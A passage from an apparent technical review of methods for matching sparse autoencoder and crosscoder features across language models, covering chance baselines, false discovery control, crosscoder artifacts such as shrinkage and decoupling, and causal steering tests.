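Measuring the chance level is safer. The researcher breaks the link between the two networks, for example by pairing each document's activations in A with a different document's activations in B, and then repeats the entire search. Shuffling whole documents preserves how often each feature fires and how its firing clusters within documents, apart from small losses where the lengths differ. The best correlations from the repeated search form a null distribution, which is the distribution of results when no real relationship exists.

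The repeated search must include every choice involved in the original search. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this for whole layers by shuffling the inputs of one model, recomputing the similarity of every pair of layers and again taking the highest. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that wider networks and a larger choice of layers both inflate similarity scores. After correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained significant.

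For features, the null should also depend on firing frequency. In the example with 10 active tokens per feature, about 8,000 of A's 16,384 features have a chance partner with a correlation near 0.2, but only about 23 have one near 0.3. Suppose the real comparison finds 12,000 features with a partner at 0.2 or above and 9,000 with one at 0.3 or above. Up to two thirds of the first group could be chance matches, but only about 0.3% of the second. With a single null for all features, the frequent features would make a cutoff of 0.2 look safe for the rare ones too.

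The share of accepted matches that are false is called the false discovery rate. To control it, the researcher gives each feature a p-value, the fraction of shuffled searches in which its best candidate scored at least as high as in the real one. If none of the 16,384 features had a real partner, accepting every p-value below 0.05 would still produce about 819 matches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

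$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,q$$

If the tests are independent, the expected false discovery rate is then at most $q$. Features in a dictionary aren't independent, but the guarantee also holds under some kinds of positive dependence. With $q = 0.05$ and 4,000 accepted matches, the largest allowed p-value is 0.012. The smallest possible p-value with 100 shuffles is 1/101, or 0.0099, which is just low enough. With only 40 real matches, the limit is 0.00012, which requires more than 8,000 shuffles unless the researcher pools the null results of features with similar frequencies.

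*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies false discovery control to the related question of which features carry information about a given task. To keep the calculation manageable, it first selects the features with the highest average activation. A matching study that did the same would leave out rare features, which are the most likely to be falsely matched and may be the ones an auditor most needs an answer about.

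Passing such a test shows only that two features are related. With a million tokens, the chance level is below 0.005 by the formula for frequent features, so a feature for doctors and a feature for hospitals would pass easily with a correlation of 0.1. Shuffling can't determine what cutoff separates pairs that represent the same concept from pairs that represent related concepts. To set that cutoff, researchers need examples of both, such as matches between two dictionaries trained on the same network and near misses that a person has checked.

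The gap between the two standards can be large. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested, for 512 features in each of three settings, whether a feature's match in another SAE had the same effect on the output. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. Of the 512 real matches in each setting, 54, 230 and 356 passed, so matching was much better than chance in every setting, but between 30% and 89% of the pairs still failed. No weak match passed in these settings, and even among strong matches in one layer of the vision model DINOv2, 208 of 512 failed.

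### What filtering does to the conclusion

Lan and colleagues carried out one of the first large comparisons of SAE features across language models, in 2024. They didn't expect separately trained dictionaries to contain identical features. Their hypothesis was that the features have similar relations to one another in each network, so that, for example, the directions for "king" and "queen" are about equally close in both. They tested this in four steps:

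1. They ran the same text through both networks and paired each feature in one dictionary with the most correlated feature in the other.
2. They removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and applied the filters described earlier for "non-concept" tokens (such as punctuation), shared keywords and shared partners.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA finds linear combinations of the main directions in each space that correlate most strongly, then averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether features that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.
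4. They paired the remaining features at random, usually 100 times, and calculated how often the random pairings scored as high as the real one.

The real pairings scored much higher than random ones. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was 0.195, compared with an average of 0.0004 for random pairings. In the Pythia comparison, nearly all pairs of layers after the first had p-values of 0.01 or less, which is too many for multiple testing to explain.

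But these scores describe only the pairs left after step 2, typically about 20% of them. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the token filters left 8,170 of 32,768 pairs, and removing shared partners left 4,796. The filters can change the score a lot. When Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained from different seeds on a tiny one-layer model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. In one Pythia comparison, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

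A good argument for the filters is that two features can share a top token but respond to different things. If that token is "!", one feature may respond to names in "I am BOB!" and the other to food in "that cat ate!", so matching them on the exclamation mark would be a mistake. Filtering out seven randomly chosen tokens left the score at 0.73, so discarding arbitrary pairs doesn't raise it. Filtering alone also can't make the score significant, because the random pairings use the same filtered features.

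However, a score of 0.94 after filtering means only that the remaining features have very similar relations in the two dictionaries. The dictionaries as a whole may be less similar. The features about names and food may be real, shared concepts that the method failed to pair. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar. Anyone who quotes the score should also quote the share of pairs that remained.

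That share depends on the SAEs as well as the networks. Only 2% to 4% of pairs remained with SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 20% to 30% with public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion. Two of their own SAEs, trained on the same layer of the same network from different seeds, had an average SVCCA of 0.376. That is much lower than the 0.70 between two Gemma models, even though a network is surely at least as similar to itself as to another network.

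### What a significant average says about one pair

The p-values in this study test whether the pairing as a whole is better than random, and a few good pairs can be enough to produce a significant result. Suppose that, on some simple measure of similarity, correct pairs score 0.5 and wrong pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 4,800 pairs, just 14 correct ones would raise the average by two standard errors. SVCCA isn't a simple average, and a score of 0.70 must reflect many reasonable pairs. But the score would barely change if the pairing swapped the features for Monday and Tuesday, which have similar relations to everything else.

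Some individual pairs could well be chance matches. The Pythia comparison used 30,000 tokens. If 16 of 32,768 features are active on each token, as in the public Pythia-70m SAEs, the average feature is active on only about 15 tokens, and many are active on fewer. A feature active on five tokens has about 27 unrelated candidates that share one of them, each with a correlation of 0.2. The shared token could be among the top five for both features, which could let the pair pass the keyword filter too. Lan and colleagues got similar overall scores with 90,000 tokens, which suggests that the average is reliable but doesn't rule out chance matches among rare features.

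Lan and colleagues also compared smaller groups of features. SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 features related to emotions and 0.59 for 228 features related to time. Random pairings scored 0.15 and 0.05, so part of the difference is because small groups score higher by chance. Both groups were more similar than random sets of features of the same size. A stricter test, which they suggest for future work, would compare them with equally large sets of correlated pairs on mixed topics. Without it, we can't tell whether emotion features are unusually similar or whether any well-correlated pairs would score as high.

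Lan and colleagues tested whether the shared text alone could explain the matches. They trained SAEs on a Pythia-70m with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer, then compared them with SAEs from the trained model. Similarity was very low, and about 1% of pairs remained. They concluded that their method detects what networks learn and not just the structure of text.

This control is weaker than it looks because SAEs on random networks tend to learn features for single tokens, unlike SAEs on trained networks. Low similarity between the two doesn't show how similar SAEs on two random networks would be to each other. A better baseline would compare SAEs on two separately randomised networks, which the study didn't do. If those also scored 0.70, the text alone could account for the score between trained networks.

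### Matching by label

Chance correlations between activations don't directly affect a comparison of labels. The result depends instead on how strictly the judge defines "the same".

Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the labels of features matched between layers. Their instructions included an example in which "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" get the highest rating. These labels share a topic, but many people would call them different concepts. The wording of such instructions helps set how similar two labels must be to count as a match, so papers should report it along with the numerical cutoff.

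The ratings were still informative. Pairs with closer weights more often had the same meaning, and hardly any pairs in the early layers got the highest rating, so the judge didn't approve everything. But the scale of the weights changes through the network, so the typical distance between matched weights differed between layer pairs, and a cutoff chosen for layers 19 and 20 can't be reused elsewhere without a new check. The low ratings in early layers may also understate the number of real matches. Paired features there sometimes activated together, and Balagansky and colleagues suspect that features in early layers each respond to several concepts and are hard to describe.

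When labels are compared as vectors, stock phrases such as "words related to" make them all look alike, which may be part of why unrelated labels can have a cosine of 0.8. Giving common elements less weight should help. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested this idea on the related task of matching mathematical statements between two proof assistants. They described each statement by its average SAE activations and multiplied each feature by $\log\frac{N}{1 + n_f}$, where $n_f$ is the number of the $N$ statements on which feature $f$ is active. For one pair of proof assistants, this weighting raised the score from 0.49 to 0.90, where 1 means that the right statement always ranked first. A random dictionary with the same weighting scored only 0.35, so the learned features mattered as well.

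Even with a strict judge, labels alone can't distinguish features that share a label. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features only by semantic similarity, which worked well in some examples but not others. Labels are probably more useful as a second check on pairs found by comparing activations. The two checks should use different text. If two unrelated features happen to share their strongest snippets, their activations will be correlated, and an explainer given those snippets will also label them similarly.

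### Agreement by construction

A joint dictionary avoids the search for partners. SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, has one dictionary of 32,768 features for four base models with one to two billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces activations $a_m$, and its own decoder. In half of the training steps, the models choose the active features together:

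$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big)$$

Dividing by the length $\|a_m\|$ gives each model equal weight in selecting features. In the other steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four. The training loss penalizes a model's errors in reconstructing both its own activations and another model's. After training, each model can select features alone.

SharedSAE's shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. When each model selected its features alone, the median correlation of a feature's activations between models was 0.785. It was 0.428 for separate SAEs, whose features Ognev and colleagues matched afterwards by best correlation. If anything, this comparison favors the separate SAEs, because only their features were matched by searching for the best partner. Even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds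 reached only 0.770. A feature's 50 most active positions also overlapped more between two models, with a median of 31.5 in common, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs.

To estimate the scores expected by chance, Ognev and colleagues shuffled features 100 times among others with similar firing frequencies. The chance level was about 0 for the correlations and for the overlap of top positions. But for one measure of how evenly the four models use a feature, random pairings scored 3.65 out of a possible 4, so the observed 3.88 is much weaker evidence than it would seem without this comparison.

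The evidence for shared meaning covers fewer features. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 features and kept labels that scored at least 0.9 for clarity, a measure meant to show that a label is specific and unambiguous. With one label per shared feature, 10.6% of feature-model pairs passed, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for the separate SAEs. About 17% of the features had a shared label that passed in at least one model, and these labels averaged 0.85 for clarity across all four models. When each model got its own label and the clearest one was used for all four, 30% of features qualified, with an average of 0.89. These averages seem to include the model in which the label passed, so the average for the other three is probably lower. Clear labels seem to transfer between models, but most of the sampled features didn't have one.

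In a separate test, labels written independently for each of the four models described the same concept for 88 of 90 features (98%). Most of these features came from a pool chosen for wide use and high correlation between models, so this rate isn't an estimate for the whole dictionary.

Matched features were even less similar in their causal roles. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature an input score, for how well it reflects the text that activates it, and an output score, for how strongly it affects what the model writes. Between models, the correlations were 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. Two features could have equally high output scores and still promote different words, so these correlations don't establish that matched features have the same effects. In a more direct test, the researchers added each feature's direction to the activations and compared the 30 tokens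 it promoted most. The median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the similarity, because one feature about geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional alignment as partial.

The main objection to such results is that training forces the agreement. If the models choose active features together, a feature is zero on the same tokens in every model, and these shared zeros alone produce a high correlation. Suppose a rarely active feature has strengths with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on its active tokens, and that the strengths in two models are completely unrelated. The correlation over all tokens is still approximately

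$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is 0.8 if $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$. SharedSAE's correlation under joint selection, 0.90, is therefore weak evidence that the strengths agree.

Ognev and colleagues reply that the models still agree when each one selects features alone. Agreement under joint selection does not guarantee this. With an earlier method, SPARC, the median correlation was 0.94 under joint selection but 0.00 when each model selected alone, although the models agreed on a core of about 7,600 frequently used features. With SharedSAE, the median correlation fell only to 0.785 when each model selected alone, and it was 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data.

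Solo selection doesn't fully answer the objection, because training also rewards agreement between the encoders. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the penalty for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap of top positions. Part of the agreement therefore comes from that penalty, though most of the correlation remained without it. Ognev and colleagues also compared strengths only on tokens where both models used the feature, but dropped this analysis because it added nothing to the overall correlation. So the evidence for shared contexts is better than the evidence for correlated strengths.

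They also reply that new models can be added after training. They froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for a model that had not been used to train the dictionary, and its features agreed with the original models' just as well. This is useful for anyone who wants to reuse labels. But the new encoder learned to reproduce the features that the original models select, so its success shows only that the new model's activations contain the necessary information, not that the model represents the same concepts in its own computation.

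Shuffling a dictionary's features can't show how much agreement the training creates, because the training has already happened. A better control would retrain the whole system with one of the four networks replaced by a randomised one. If the correlations stayed near 0.785, most of the agreement would come from the text and the training method.

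## When a shared concept is reported as a difference

A false exclusive, a shared concept reported as unique to one network, makes two networks look more different than they are. It is an easier mistake to make than a false match, which makes them look more alike. One good partner is enough to show that two networks share a concept, but to show that only one network has it, a researcher must rule out every place in the other network where the concept could be. A failure to find a partner looks the same as a real absence, whether it comes from a gap in the other dictionary or from a filter.

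Crosscoders make a good test case because they don't require matching features across networks. Each feature has a decoder for both networks from the start, so if a shared concept is still reported as exclusive to one network, faulty matching can't be the cause.

### The relative decoder norm

In a crosscoder, the evidence of absence is a short decoder. If a feature's decoder has length 0 in one network, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of that network's activations. Lindsey and colleagues' relative decoder norm, $R$, expresses this as one decoder's share of the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared base models with their chat versions and used a slightly different formula:

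$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

They call a feature chat-only if $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is between 0.9 and 1.0, base-only if it is between 0 and 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They leave the rest unclassified.

Both formulas give 0.5 when the two decoders are equally long and 1 when the base decoder has zero length, but they differ in between. If the base decoder is $r$ times as long as the chat decoder, with $r$ at most 1, then $\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - r/2$ and $R = 1/(1+r)$. A cutoff of 0.9 on $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ therefore lets through features whose base decoder is up to a fifth as long as the chat decoder. A feature at that limit scores 0.83 on Lindsey and colleagues' formula, below the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required.

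When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average $R$ of 0.888. A feature with that value has a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.94, so it would count as exclusive to Llama under only one of the two rules.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues point out that the standard crosscoder's penalty on decoder lengths, which they call the L1 penalty, can remove useful decoders as well as useless ones. They call the loss of a useful decoder complete shrinkage.

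Suppose a concept has strength $b$ in the base model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $s$. The base model's part of the loss is $(b - s)^2 + \lambda s$. This is smallest at $s = b - \lambda/2$, or at $s = 0$ if $b$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, training takes 0.3 off every strength. Now consider a feature for apologies and a feature for greetings, in an invented example:

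| | Strength in chat model | Strength in base model | Reconstructed strengths | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Greetings | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 and 0 | 1 |

The greetings feature now counts as chat-only, although the base model represents greetings at a quarter of the chat model's strength. Without the penalty, the feature's $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ would be 0.875, below the cutoff. The missing 0.25 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

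In latent decoupling, other features reconstruct the base model's share of the concept. Take a concept that both models represent identically, with activation $\alpha$ and decoders of length 1. A single shared feature has a penalty of $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$. The crosscoder could instead learn two features that are always active together, one with only a base decoder and one with only a chat decoder. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty, $\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1) = 2\alpha$. The loss therefore does not favour the shared feature, and one shared concept can turn into two false exclusives, one for each model.

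Decoupling can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose models A and B both use a concept in some contexts, but only A uses it in certain others, and only B in still others. An accurate description needs three features, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own. Two features, one for all of A's contexts and one for all of B's, achieve the same loss with one fewer feature.

A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their lengths. The training loss then doesn't favor shortening a useful decoder, and a decoupled pair takes up two of the limited active places where a shared feature needs one. But BatchTopK is biased toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) will displace an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so the crosscoder can miss real differences. Minder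 and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting active features separately for each model. They got more chat-only features, but also more decoupling, and no increase in features that were truly specific to the chat model.

### Latent scaling

To find false exclusives, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, takes the feature's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that fits best:

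$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\langle d_j^{\text{chat}},\, h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rangle}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation on input $x_i$. Fitting the chat model's activations in the same way gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one. A chat-specific feature may still have a ratio somewhat above 0, because its direction can overlap with those of other concepts.

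If a feature is either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at 30% strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on 30% of them.

Two more ratios show which artifact is responsible. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ comes from fitting the feature to what the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ comes from fitting it to the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the greetings example, with the feature itself left out of the fit, the base model's error contains the concept at strength 0.25 and the chat model's at strength 1, so $\nu^\varepsilon = 0.25$, while $\nu^r = 0$. For the decoupled pair, $\nu^\varepsilon = 0$ and $\nu^r = 1$. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as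 chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

### How many exclusive features were false

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder 134. The researchers then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Here a chat-only (or fine-tuned-only) feature counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6:

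| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoders did worst on the two models with narrower fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning probably adds few new concepts, so false exclusives make up a larger share of the reported differences, as in the earlier example with 10,000 features.

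The BatchTopK results have high precision but not high recall. On the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had scaling ratios below 0.2, so the norm cutoff missed at least 167 features with good evidence of being chat-specific. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchTopK crosscoders often miss the features responsible for narrowly trained behaviour, so the zeros in the table don't show that fine-tuning changed nothing.

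Some of the false exclusives on Gemma were recognisable as decoupled pairs. In 109 cases, a chat-only and a base-only feature had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Since there were 3,176 chat-only features, such pairs can account for only a small part of the problem, and most decoupling must involve more complicated combinations of features. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. The chat model may well use these concepts in new places, but the concepts themselves are not new. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from a new use of an existing one, which Minder and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

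### The same artifact at three stages

A causal test gave the same verdict. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat-decoder contributions of a set $S$ of features,

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another, between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. If the features in $S$ contain what chat training added, the divergence should fall.

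The researchers took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, and compared the top and bottom half of each ranking on 512 conversations. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over nine tokens near the start of the response by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes worse. False exclusives would have this effect, because the base model already represents the concept and the patch adds it a second time. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

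Adding all the features reduced the early divergence by 78% with either crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the other crosscoder, but using its decoder norms to identify the responsible features gave the wrong ones. The reduction was only 59% over whole responses, and the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. Much of the early effect came from the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Swapping in the chat model's activations on those tokens alone worked about as well as adding the better half of the features.

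The artifact also affected the label scores. Minder and colleagues used a hard version of detection, in which the non-activating snippets resemble the activating ones in meaning. The L1 features with the most shrinkage and decoupling scored clearly lower than the other chat-only features, while BatchTopK features scored about the same whatever their ratios. Someone who saw only the L1 results might diagnose too many exclusive features, poor labels and a failed causal test. All three problems largely disappeared when the researchers changed the sparsity method.

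A label can describe a false exclusive well, so the low label scores are probably due to how often the affected features were active. Features that are active in many contexts are hard to describe, and in the L1 crosscoder the error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with activation frequency. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things, which they traced to competition for space. In synthetic data, exclusive features became unusually active with 700 concepts and 1,024 features, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 features. Discarding features with low label scores would therefore remove some false exclusives, but also true ones that are active in many contexts.

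### Dense and mixture-of-experts networks

Minder and colleagues' five comparisons each paired a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small networks that they had trained separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was dense, so every token passed through all of its weights. The other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks.

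A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though each feature's two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much such different networks share. They may be right, but the cosines are weak evidence, because even a feature that two separately trained networks truly share could have a cosine near zero. A few of the features had a cosine near −1, which the study does not explain and which unrelated directions would not produce.

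Chaudhari and colleagues then adopted a remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who had reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared. The reserved features have identical decoders in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, so that they absorb common patterns and leave the exclusive features more specific. With separately trained networks, penalties in that range gave poor reconstructions, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to use about 0.7 times the normal penalty. They suggest that the lower penalties failed because the two networks' activations were too different. The identical decoders may have contributed, since they force each reserved feature to have the same direction in both networks.

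Chaudhari and colleagues also had to change the norm cutoffs. Comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version usually produce three separate peaks in the decoder norms, one for each exclusive group and one for the shared group. This comparison produced no clear peaks, so they set the cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7. They counted 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense network and 18,940 shared, and inferred that the mixture of experts learns fewer features of its own. But at a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.7, the other network's decoder is still 60% as long. Many of these "exclusive" features may contribute substantially to both networks, and the researchers didn't test what the features mean or what effects they have.

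### Which thresholds transfer

Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoLens*, used crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods within one model. They call a feature specific to one condition if its decoder there is at least four times as long as in any other. Converted to the same scale, the published cutoffs are far apart:

| | Rule for an exclusive feature | Longest decoder allowed elsewhere, relative to the longest |
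|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ above 0.95 | 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of at least 0.9 | 20% |
| Bhatia and colleagues | at least 4 times the next longest | 25% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ above 0.7 | 60% |

The numbers also depend on how many models the crosscoder covers and how wide they are. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on three models: a student before training, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. When a feature is shared equally, each model has a third of the total norm, and a model "dominates" a feature if its share exceeds one half. Two of the teachers had activation vectors with 3,584 entries, while the student's had 1,536. Yu and colleagues measure a decoder's size by the sum of its absolute entries. By that measure, a teacher's decoder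 would typically look 1.5 times larger than a student's decoder of the same Euclidean length, so they divide the sum by the square root of the model's width. On the few features that these teachers dominated, the student's share averaged 0.19, nearly a third of the teacher's. Minder and colleagues' rule would leave a feature with those shares unclassified.

Decoder norms also don't show changes in how often a model uses a concept. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoder, the student's decoders were nearly the same before and after training. To compare the student's use of features, they fed each version's activations into both student inputs and kept the teacher's input fixed. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training. A report based on norms alone would list that feature as shared.

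The cutoff can instead be fitted to the data. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) models the norms as a mixture of bell curves and puts the boundaries between them. This adapts to each pair of models, but it draws boundaries even if the distribution has no real groups, as in the dense comparison. Even clear groups may not reflect real differences between the models, since Minder and colleagues found that the L1 crosscoder's distinct peaks were largely a product of its loss.

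A safer approach is to measure how many features a method wrongly labels as exclusive when there is no real difference to find. Kassem and colleagues ran their method on two identical copies of a model, and every norm fell between 0.492 and 0.506. Bhatia and colleagues train a second crosscoder on data with the conditions shuffled, and trust the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many exclusive features as the shuffled one. They also repeat the classification at ratios of 2, 3, 6 and 8, and use latent scaling to reclassify exclusive features that help explain the other conditions. If the real crosscoder fails the shuffling test, they mark the analyses that rely on it as unsupported, but don't conclude that the conditions are the same.

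These procedures should transfer better than any single cutoff. The choice of BatchTopK over an L1 penalty should too, at least between a model and its fine-tuned version, where it held up in all five comparisons. Latent scaling is also restricted to such pairs, because it fits one model's direction to the other model's activations. That direction has no meaning in a separately trained network, so the fit would be near zero for almost any feature and would wrongly confirm the feature as exclusive. Researchers would first have to translate the direction, perhaps with a linear map like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted between Llama and Qwen, and an error in the map would then look like a difference between the networks.

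## What causal tests catch and what they miss

Causal tests can catch errors that comparing activations or labels can't, but each test supports a narrower claim than most comparisons report. Suppose a pipeline matches a feature in network A with one in network B and labels both "apologies". If steering A with its feature produces more apologies, the feature can affect A's output. But A might not use that feature when it apologises without steering, and the experiment doesn't test B.

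### Which test each claim needs

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature can affect A's output | Steer A with the feature, and with random directions that disturb the activations equally |
| A relies on the feature | Ablate it on ordinary text, alone and together with related features |
| The label describes the feature's effect | Steer up and down at several strengths, and look for effects the label doesn't mention |
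| The matched features do the same thing | Change each one in its own network, on the same inputs and at comparable strengths |
| B lacks the concept | Search B without relying on its dictionary, then run a causal test on whatever turns up |

No experiment can fully establish the last claim, because a search that finds nothing may just have been a poor search.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims into three levels, following a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened on one particular input if something had been different). Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. A detection score, for example, is evidence that a label is associated with a feature's activations, but not that the feature plays the role the label seems to imply. Joshi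 and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the experiments behind them. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", so some of these gaps may only reflect how the field usually words its claims.

Steering and ablation also test different things. Successful steering shows that a feature is sufficient to produce an effect under the tested conditions, but the network may normally produce that effect in another way. Ablation tests whether the network needs the feature. If removing the feature doesn't change the effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

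### Labels that fit the text but not the effect

Researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one cell of a grid. The rows of the grid are what to steer with (one feature, several features together, or a random direction) and the columns are steering strengths. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in four phases:

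1. They collected answers to 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones about things like recipes and car repair.
2. They found words that were common in the introspective answers and rare in the practical ones (for Qwen, eight words including "consciousness"), and grouped the answers by whether they contained these words.
3. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on introspective answers with these words than on the other answers. They checked the ranking with resampled data and the contrast between groups with shuffled data.
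4. They steered with high-ranking features at a range of strengths, adding $c\,d/\|d\|$ to the activations at every token, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $c$ the strength.

One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 96 answers at each strength:

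| Strength $c$ | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should not have made disclaimers less common. At a steering strength of +500, Qwen instead wrote about its deep contemplation. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength passed a check for repetitive wording, compared with 89 without steering, so part of the change came from the text breaking down.

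A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written mainly as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as normal. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, since the feature was turned down, but the label gives no reason to expect the switch to "we". A test that only counted disclaimers would have missed that switch. These figures come from 36 answers to three prompts at each strength.

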